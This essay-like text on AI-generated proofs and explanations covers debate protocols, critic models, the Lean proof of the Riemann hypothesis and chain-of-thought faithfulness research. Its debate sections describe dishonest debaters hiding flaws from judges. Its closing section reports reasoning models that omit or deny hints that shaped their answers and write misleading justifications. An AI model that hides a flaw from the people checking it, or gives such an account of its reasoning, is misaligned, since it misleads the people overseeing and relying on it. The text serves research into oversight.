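Splitting a question into subquestions can also limit what influences each answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways for a model to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The model either reasoned in ordinary prose, wrote subquestions and answers in one text, or answered each subquestion in a fresh session that did not include the original question.

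| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed when researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate sessions | 81.8% | 33.6% |

When the model answered the subquestions separately, it relied more on what it had written, and a misleading hint in the original question did less damage. But the separation also kept useful context out of the subquestions, and accuracy fell by about four points.

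### Critics that point to the flaw

Another approach leaves the argument whole and has a model suggest where it fails. The person then only has to judge whether the suggested flaw is real, which is often easier than finding one.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to find flaws in short summaries. Those who saw a model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries written to mislead. Models can be better at recognizing a bad answer than at explaining what is wrong with it, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. If a model doesn't criticize a step, that is therefore weak evidence that the step is sound.

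In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT on code in which contractors had inserted bugs. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example. For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more of these false reports. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and made fewer false reports.

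*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that criticism from a weaker model improved a stronger one, both while it was answering and during training, although the improvement depended heavily on the quality of the criticism. None of these studies measured the share of wrong steps in a long argument that a reader with a critic finds and repairs, which is needed for the error calculation.

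### When every piece looks fine

Without the surrounding context, a sensible judgment of one piece can be wrong about the whole. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the model read a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand, and summarized it as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the man is asking for a dance. Some facts can't be recognized from any single piece. A novel may show growing resentment through dozens of details, each too minor for a chapter summary, and a mystery may reveal only at the end which early detail mattered.

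Ought's judges had the same difficulty with a claim that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer was mocking immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review, so no short quotation could rebut the claim.

Missing assumptions are harder to notice because the checker has no statement to examine. In another of Ought's examples, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading. These seemed enough to prove the claim, but the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The method accepted nine false claims under the ordinary setting, and in eight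 of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence.

A format like Lamport's helps here because it makes showing that the subclaims are enough a separate step, which somebody has to justify. But Ought's judges had to assess that step and still missed the gap.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. The judge examines one disputed claim, then one of the claims supporting it, and so on until only a simple question remains, so the judge doesn't have to read the whole argument. This works if the honest system can lead the judge to the flaw in the other system's argument.

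Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that checking an argument step by step often fails to find the error. They had people play the debaters and found that a dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither knew where the error was. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no fast method of finding them is known. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and the dishonest one can keep splitting the range into smaller pieces. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will find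 the flaw 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, the judge sees 20 good steps, just as in an honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worry more about ordinary reasoning, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, a debater defending an answer that may be wrong picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, either the debater is defending something true or they have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

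Honest arguments can look just as long and fragile. An expert may know an answer through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, so an argument built only from steps the layperson can check may differ greatly from the expert's own reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that even a short calculation by an AI system can be too long to write out in a form people could judge.

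Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument if it is either small enough that we would find a flaw by searching or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A system called the prover splits a claim into subclaims, and another called the estimator estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and together. The prover then chooses one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until the last round, when a person judges a simple question. The prover gains only by correctly identifying the direction of an error, and gains more if the error is larger.

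Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but no chance that all ten are true together, so the conclusion fails. Because the prover can't locate the flaw it has hidden, it can only pick a subclaim at random and call the estimate too low. It gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

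But an estimator could give the same numbers when all ten subclaims are true. Each estimate would be only 10 points off, yet the estimator would reject a correct conclusion. The protocol therefore protects honest provers only when small errors about the subclaims cannot cause a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*.

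An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has *ρ* = 10. The claim that most studies support a drug is more stable. If two-thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* = 4. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ* raised to the number of levels. With five levels, the drug claim needs about 1,000 debates, and the argument that needs all ten subclaims takes about 100,000, which is no better than picking branches at random.

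Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable way to split the problem and can answer every subquestion itself. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator of limited size can beat it on average, even if the argument is unstable. When the honest prover's conditions fail, the protocol errs towards rejecting good arguments, which is safer than accepting bad ones.

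The practical limits are considerable. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2 raised to the power 3 × *q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per level. For ten subclaims, that factor is 2³⁰, or about a billion. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its construction requires already knowing the right answers. The guarantee holds only on average across questions, and the paper includes no experiments. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors later corrected it.

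Mathematical proofs usually need every step, so this method suits them poorly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean and use the estimates only for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

### What splitting preserves outside formal proof

Splitting has worked best on tasks where each piece contained everything needed to judge it. The Towers of Hanoi had this property by design, and newer proof-checking methods attach assumptions and goals to every step to try to create it. In ordinary arguments, someone has to decide what context each piece needs, and that decision can be wrong in ways that checking the pieces won't reveal.

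People also seem to be worse at checking than assumed in the error calculation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people reviewing the work of AI agents. With a standard display of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another study, in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed a specific fault.

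Most of this research has also stayed in the laboratory. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

When each step of an informal argument has been approved individually, that is only moderate evidence that the argument is right, and the evidence gets weaker as the number of steps grows. Splitting an argument into steps is still useful because readers can see exactly what to doubt and critics can point to a particular line. But someone who understands the subject should also read the argument as a whole and look for anything it needs that none of the steps provides.

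## From machine-checked proof to readable mathematics

A reader checking an informal argument for gaps can always miss one. Formal proofs are a better starting point because the kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean rejects any proof in which a step doesn't follow. The explainer then only has to make a valid argument readable, but this has turned out to be hard. The largest attempt so far began in November 2026, when an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as 17.5 million lines of Lean.

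### Two kinds of translation

An explainer can shorten a formal proof or translate it into ordinary mathematical language. The kernel can check the shortened proof but not the translation.

The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even can be proved in Lean in more than one way. One proof unpacks the definition, so that *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, gives *k* + *m* as half of the sum, and leaves the arithmetic to an automatic tactic. A shorter proof cites the theorem from Mathlib, Lean's main library. The kernel accepts both, so either can replace the other without risking an error. In English, the longer proof becomes "*a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*)". A careless translator might write instead that the sum is even because *a* and *b* are equal. Lean would still certify the theorem, since the kernel checks only the code.

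A shorter proof isn't always clearer. A one-line citation is about as short as a proof can get, but it doesn't explain why the theorem holds to a reader who doesn't already know.

The kernel can confirm that a rewritten proof establishes the same theorem as the original, with every step valid and none missing. But the rewritten proof may rest on a completely different idea, so readers can't assume that it shows how the original worked.

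One could try to test an English version by having a model translate it back into Lean and then running the kernel. This test is weak because the model can repair or replace a faulty step as it translates, so the Lean proof may not match the English one. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found the two did not correspond.

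### Whether the theorem says what people mean

Before anyone translates a proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Small details can make a familiar-looking statement mean something else. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

Eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean code. As Torres summarizes them: Does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language? Does the code run through Lean without errors? Does it really establish that statement? And does it get through only because of a flaw in the kernel? Answering the first requires a reader who knows the mathematics, but programs can answer the other three fairly well. One such program, comparator, checks that the proof establishes exactly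 the statement in a separate challenge file, so nobody can make a theorem trivial by quietly changing a definition.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function *ζ*(*s*), whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathlib's version states that if *ζ*(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement has to exclude 1 explicitly because Lean requires every function to return a value everywhere, and the zeta function has no value at 1. Mathlib contained this statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have tailored it to fit the proof.

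### Seventeen million lines in a week

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released the proof, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It covers the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge said there was no paper because a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted three days later that this figure was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he bet that most of it was unnecessary.

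The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) documents a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which also finished on 21 November. It compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and replayed every file through Lean's kernel. A second, independently written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and theorems) on which the five theorems depend.

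People then tried to make the proof shorter. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, tracked most of the line counts:

| Version | Date (November 2026) | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Original proof | 20 | 17,507,967 |
| Original after community trimming | 26 | 13,737,791 |
| Compact rewrite | 25 | about 76,000 |
| Readable rewrite, when the community imported it | 25 | 477,927 |
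| Readable rewrite after two more days of edits | 27 | 480,238 |

The trimming removed about a fifth of the original. The big reduction came from a rewrite that Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted on 25 November in two editions, one readable and one compact. Rubinstein puts the readable edition at about 300,000 lines, well below Dehaye's count, perhaps because they counted different sets of files. By either count it is far shorter than the original, and the compact edition is about 230 times shorter. At one line per second, reading the original would take 203 days without sleep, and reading the compact edition would take 21 hours.

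Both editions prove the same five theorems as the original. By 26 November Rubinstein had run the compact edition through comparator, which took five hours and confirmed the match with the challenge file. Six kernels accepted the proof. These checks showed, without anyone having to read the proof, that a rewrite replacing nearly everything between the axioms and the conclusion had introduced no errors. None of the ordinary-language explanations discussed so far has a comparable guarantee.

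Sernau's team made two editions. The one for readers is at least four times as long as the compact one, so the team evidently thought that people need material that the kernel does not.

Progress then stalled. Dehaye reports that contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes by the morning of 27 November, but the proof stayed at about 480,000 lines and the number of declarations behind the final theorem fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye interprets this as a local minimum, where small edits no longer help and only a new idea would. That conclusion rests on only two days of changes, but it fits the history of human proofs, which usually got much shorter when someone found a better concept.

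Dehaye, who once worked on the zeta function, also found the shorter proof inelegant. At one point it uses a positive number without computing it. A kernel requires only that the number exists, but a mathematician would want to know what it is and why it appears there.

### Guides to a proof that nobody had read

The translation into ordinary language began almost as quickly. On 21 November Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the zeta function case, written with the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini, and a day later he expanded it to 265 pages.

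Rubinstein's guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to a main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates for Dirichlet characters. Zeros of the zeta function affect sums over primes, so a strong enough bound on such a sum can rule out zeros that would contradict the hypothesis. The guide proves the two estimates from published theorems, but it only reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language. It proves none of them outright, though it works through the simplest case in full and identifies what it takes from the Lean code.

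The guide therefore gives readers a conditional argument that the Riemann hypothesis holds if the thirteen hypotheses do. In Lamport's terms, it presents the top levels of the proof and omits the lower ones. Its great merit is that it numbers the steps whose proofs it omits, so readers know what they are taking on trust. A smoother account could easily have hidden this. Readers must also trust that each hypothesis in English matches something the Lean code proves, because no kernel has checked that correspondence.

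More guides followed within days. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists those available by 30 November. Rubinstein had added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola had produced a 73-page account, drafted by Claude, that states which steps are taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki had built an interactive atlas that links the argument to the lines of code.

Mathematicians could soon describe the proof's outline, but not its central idea. On the first day, Terence Tao noted that the proof draws on much of the Langlands program, a large body of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with other fields. In an article of 24 November that McBurnett quotes, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." A week later, eleven days after the release, the number theorist Jack Thorne had enough to say about the proof to lecture on it in Cambridge.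 According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre, which suggests that many others wanted help understanding it.

Within ten days, the company Axiom also extended the method to a further version of the hypothesis, for whole families of number fields, although the extension still depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized or built in. While this resembles the test of transfer, in which a reader uses what an explanation taught to solve new problems, it is poor evidence that people had understood the method, since Axiom builds AI provers.

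McBurnett also describes a proof of the same hypothesis that was much easier to read than Alpöge's but wrong. Alessandro Masullo wrote the 940-page proof without AI, in ordinary mathematical language, and it appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

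### How machine proofs differ from people's

The Riemann proof may be an extreme case, since its author was trying to make it long as a joke. But several measurements suggest that AI-written proofs are generally longer than human-written ones and organized differently.

*Lean Census* (2026) compares three human-written libraries with four AI-written ones. The largest AI-written library, Tau Ceti, has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. The study counts tokens, the small units into which Lean divides code, and inline claims, which are facts proved within a larger proof without a name that other proofs can cite.

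| Measure | Human-written libraries | AI-written libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Median proof length | 10 to 17 tokens | 22 to 49 tokens |
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21 to 0.64 | 0.81 to 3.22 |
| Theorems with at least one inline claim | 10% to 21% | 25% to 50% |
| New facts stated per 100 tactic steps | 6 to 8 | 12 to 21 |

An inline claim is a problem when the fact it proves would be useful elsewhere, because the next author who needs that fact has to prove it again. Inline claims aren't a fault in themselves, though. In every library, even Mathlib (0.28 against 0.09), theorems that other declarations use have more of them than theorems nobody uses.

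Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measures how much of this repetition an author avoids. Suppose we expand a proof by writing out every intermediate result in full each time the proof uses it. Let *U* be the length of this expanded version, *S* the length if every repeated piece appears only once, and *A* the length of the proof as its author wrote it. In simplified form,

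share of available compression realized = (*U* − *A*) / (*U* − *S*).

Aryal's figures for the share of the compression that authors realize are 73% for Mathlib and 31% for 96 projects from the library of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. If *U* is 1,000 steps and *S* is 200, an author writes 416 steps at the first rate and 752 at the second.

Part of this gap arises because OpenAI's proofs use automatic tactics more often, and these expand into many low-level steps. When Aryal looked only at proofs without them, the shares rose to 86% for Mathlib and 55% for OpenAI. The automation also explains most of the extra length. With automation set aside, OpenAI's proofs have no more repetition that could be avoided than Mathlib's, but less of it was actually avoided.

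Aryal also finds that 40% of the proofs in OpenAI's library are longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. An intermediate claim saves space if the proof uses it several times, and adds length if the proof uses it once or never. These percentages measure economy more than clarity, because a claim used only once can still help people see where the argument is heading. Lamport's structured proofs contain many such claims by design.

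A December 2026 paper proposes a related quantity, "compression debt", which measures how much of a proof its author wrote out in full instead of dividing into named lemmas that later work can use. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written news item, summarizes the paper's abstract. The researchers compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with 156,127 theorems in Mathlib. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times longer and had much more compression debt. The gap is larger than in *Lean Census*, presumably because a library's median theorem is a small lemma and a project's main theorem is not.

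Both people and AI agents were less likely to build on theorems with high compression debt. When the researchers took length into account, agents built on theorems with the same amount of debt as people did. So the agents tend to build on well-organized mathematics but don't write it. Later maintenance is unlikely to close the gap, since years of review shortened human proofs by only a few percent.

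Automatic tidying does no better. *LeanPolish* (2026) describes a tool that makes small edits to a proof and keeps those that Lean verifies. On eight problems that two AI provers had both solved, it shortened Seed-Prover's proofs by 2.7% and AxiomProver's by 1.2%. Sernau's rewrite removed more than 99% of the Riemann proof, so large reductions are possible, but they seem to require someone to reorganize the argument.

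*Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) offers a possible reason why agents leave this undone. The researchers took the recorded histories of nine large human projects in Lean, stopped them at many points, and asked an AI agent to "take the next step". They then compared the agent's choice with what the humans had done next.

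The agents mostly completed unfinished proofs, which Lean lets an author mark with the word "sorry". Between 59% and 92% of the definitions that the agents modified contained this marker, compared with 19% of those that people modified. People were 8 to 86 times as likely as the agents to delete a definition, depending on the agent. People's changes were also smaller, with a median of 20 characters compared with 84 to 150 for the agents. Most of people's changes affected definitions connected to one another, while most of the agents' changes were isolated.

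The agents also preferred to work near the axioms or the final theorem, and avoided the densely connected middle of a proof, where intermediate lemmas turn basic facts into tools for later stages. They tended to choose proofs containing steps to which a language model would assign low probability, and rewrote them in a more predictable style, while people left the overall predictability of such proofs almost unchanged.

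This matters for explanation because deleting things and improving the middle layer are much of what makes a proof easier to read. The experiment is limited, though, because its instruction was very vague and its models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) are some way behind the best ones of late 2026. Gyevnár and DeDeo concede that filling marked holes is a reasonable response to the instruction. When Sernau's team gave Claude a different goal, to shorten and reorganize, it did so on a huge scale.

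### How people came to understand a counterexample

One AI result of 2026 did become understandable quickly. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and can be reversed by another polynomial map.

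In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to look for a counterexample. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the model was working on it during the football World Cup final on 19 July. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) says that Alpöge announced the result the next day and credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The same day, Ramos and colleagues verified the result in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and others verified it in Lean.

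The counterexample is a map that takes three numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check both facts by hand, so nobody needed an explanation to believe them. But the formulas seem arbitrary. A determinant built from polynomials of this size could have more than 1,300 terms, and here all but the constant term cancel.

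On 21 July Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new. Others had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao set out to retell it with little algebraic geometry and as few miracles as possible. The main change was to start from three requirements that can be met separately, rather than from the formulas. The map must keep nearby points apart, send some distant points to the same place, and have inputs that form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space (with complex numbers as coordinates).

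The new starting point is multiplication. Take a linear polynomial and a quadratic one, in variables *u* and *v*:

*L* = *au* + *bv* and *Q* = *cu*² + *duv* + *ev*².

The map sends the pair (*L*, *Q*) to the product *LQ*, which is a cubic. Distant inputs can give the same cubic because a typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any one of them can be *L*, with the product of the other two as *Q*. In the same way, 30 is 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6.

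Nearby inputs can also collide at first, because doubling *L* and halving *Q* leaves the product unchanged. Tao prevents this with the condition

*a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1.

The left-hand side, called the resultant, is zero exactly when *L* and *Q* share a root. Setting it to 1 fixes the scale and prevents them from sharing one. If the product then changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and one can still tell which root came from *L*. So two different inputs that are close together no longer give the same output, but there are still three ways to choose a factor.

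The last requirement is the difficult one. The five numbers *a* to *e* satisfy one equation, which leaves four dimensions. To get down to three, Tao also requires the coefficient of *u*²*v* in the product to be 1, which means *ad* + *bc* = 1. Two equations of this kind usually describe a complicated curved space, but here each value of *a* gives a plane. If *a* is not zero, one can solve the equations for *d* and *e*, so *b* and *c* can be anything. If *a* is zero, the equations become *b*²*c* = 1 and *bc* = 1, which force *b* = *c* = 1 and leave *d* and *e* free. A page of algebra shows that these planes fit together smoothly into ordinary three-dimensional space, and writing the map in the new coordinates gives Alpöge's formulas, apart from trivial changes.

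We can now see why exactly three points collided. In Tao's coordinates, the point (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic

*u*²*v* − *v*³/4 = *v*(*u* − *v*/2)(*u* + *v*/2).

The three colliding points correspond to choosing *v*, *u* − *v*/2 or *u* + *v*/2 as the linear factor. This meets Lange's criterion for an explanatory proof, since it traces the striking feature of the result to a similar feature of the setup.

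The construction works only for slices of a special kind, and Tao writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for that. But he moved everything unexplained into one short calculation and told readers where it was, instead of leaving it spread over more than a thousand cancellations. Tao, whose background is in analysis, also wrote for a particular kind of reader, replacing the algebraic geometry normally used to finish the argument with estimates of how each quantity behaves as *a* approaches zero.

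The post also contains an error in text that no kernel checks. It gives the number of cancellations as 1,299, but the formula beside it evaluates to 1,329. The error is harmless because nothing depends on it. A similar error in a more important place could mislead readers about why the theorem holds, even though two proof assistants had confirmed the theorem.

Other results may take longer to explain. The counterexample fits on three lines and relies on products of small polynomials, which have been familiar for centuries. The Riemann proof is many thousands of times longer, and Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts for it. Also, nobody has tested how many readers of Tao's post could build a new counterexample.

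### Whether understanding can keep up

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao describes work like that on the Jacobian as one stage in a longer process. Someone generates a proof, verifies it and writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result enters the textbooks, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao calls this stage canonicalization and considers it the slowest and most valuable. AI systems have sped up generation and verification far more than the later stages, so Tao expects proofs to pile up after verification.

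Tao finds current AI exposition mixed. Its grammar is nearly flawless, but it often explains trivial steps at length and rushes or obscures the new ideas. He also says a proof can be too polished. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave signs, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that readers can use to see where to slow down. A text without these signs may be "easy to read and hard to learn from". This is a problem for any explainer that developers reward for smoothness.

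Mathematicians disagree about who will turn machine-checked proofs into readable mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that some young mathematician would work out the details. He now thinks this was a mistake, because claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write it up. AI companies, which now claim results by the hundred, may be removing the same incentive. Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that researchers have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, which lets them claim a theorem before they have written an explanation of it.

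Later proofs will depend on these results even if nobody goes back to explain them, so mathematics could acquire a growing layer that machines can use and people can't follow. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that this would hurt even people who care only about answers, because someone who lacks the relevant understanding often can't work out which question to ask. On this view, we can't leave that layer to machines and request results from it when we need them.

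Optimists reply that the systems that produce unreadable proofs will soon make them readable too. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, whose essay McBurnett describes, imagine AI agents that distill a vast library of machine-made mathematics for people, with mathematicians as its interpreters. (Etingof consults for Anthropic, but says his views predate that work.) There is evidence for this. In the second round of First Proof, an independent test with unpublished research problems, experts judged AI solutions on exposition as well as correctness, and seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that needed only minor revisions, if any. Sernau's 76,000 lines came five days after Alpöge's 17.5 million.

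Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, rejects this future even if it arrives. He argues that mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it, and that reading a machine's version is no substitute. He compares people who pass along AI-written explanations of AI-written proofs to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His example is Tao's Jacobian post, which he describes as a report of AI-generated thoughts. Tao disclosed only that he had discussed aspects of the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. He seems to have chosen for himself what to explain, for whom and in which language. Still, Weinreich is right that readers can't tell from the finished text how much of the thinking its author did.

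The optimists are probably right about readability. AI systems are already good at shortening formal proofs, and Tao expects their exposition to improve considerably. But the guides to the Riemann proof exist because the result was so famous that experts dropped other work to study it. Most of the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October will never get that attention. Their readers may have only a fluent AI-written account and a Lean certificate, which certifies the theorem even if the account is wrong. An AI explainer could help these readers most by numbering the steps it has not justified, as Rubinstein's guide does.

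## Whether the explanation reports how the machine reasoned

A mathematician can rely on a machine-checked proof without knowing how the machine found it. A bank that lets an AI system decide on loans has no equivalent checker for each refusal, so it needs to know what the system bases its decisions on. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the system's written reasoning accurately records this. The simple reward described earlier depends only on the final answer, so a model gets the same reward whether it describes what led to its answer or writes a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

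Suppose the system turned down the applicant in the earlier example because of her postcode, but its explanation cites only her debts. Her debts do exceed the bank's limit, so a checker could go through every line and find no error or gap. The explanation would still give a false account of how the system decided, and it would mislead the bank about an applicant with the same debts and a better postcode.

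### Hints and deleted steps

Researchers test process faithfulness indirectly, by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

In one test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the professor. In the other, researchers delete the model's written reasoning, cut it short or put a mistake in it, then have the model answer from what remains. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on what it had written.

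Both tests became common in 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote arguments for A that almost never mentioned the pattern. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points.

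Lanham and colleagues used the second test that year. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), they found that models depended more on their written reasoning as they grew to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and less beyond that. But they studied only one family of models, and a strong model may give the same answer without its written reasoning because the question is easy, in which case the test can make competence look like unfaithfulness.

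Anthropic repeated the hint test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, although a hint had demonstrably affected their answers.

### What an unmentioned hint proves

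Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. A model's calculations are spread over a huge number of parts working at once, so any short description has to leave most of them out.

The researchers ran the hint test on three small open models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the texts did not mention it. They then tested those texts in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole text with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% in one. In another, they trained the model to unlearn single steps of its reasoning and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without writing anything first. For one model, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when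 unlearned.

So a text can omit the hint and still influence the answer, but this is a weaker defence than it sounds because the hint may have shaped the text. A model given the professor's opinion may write an argument for B and then answer B because of that argument. Zaman and Srivastava found this kind of path in their own experiments. Deleting the argument would change the answer, but reading it would not reveal why the model argued for B.

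They also generated many texts for each question, because a model might mention the hint in some and not in others. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Generating more texts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in visual marks beside the options.

The 90% figure is less reassuring to someone who reads only one answer. If every text had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Zaman and Srivastava are right that researchers shouldn't call a text unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. But it makes little difference to the bank in the example whether the missing postcode makes the explanation false or merely incomplete.

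### People tracing a model's steps

A text that influences the answer is useful only if readers can tell how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can. They took the written reasoning of two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 school arithmetic problems. For each sentence, they removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate the later one. If its meaning changed, it depended on the removed sentence. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random variation could not cause the change.

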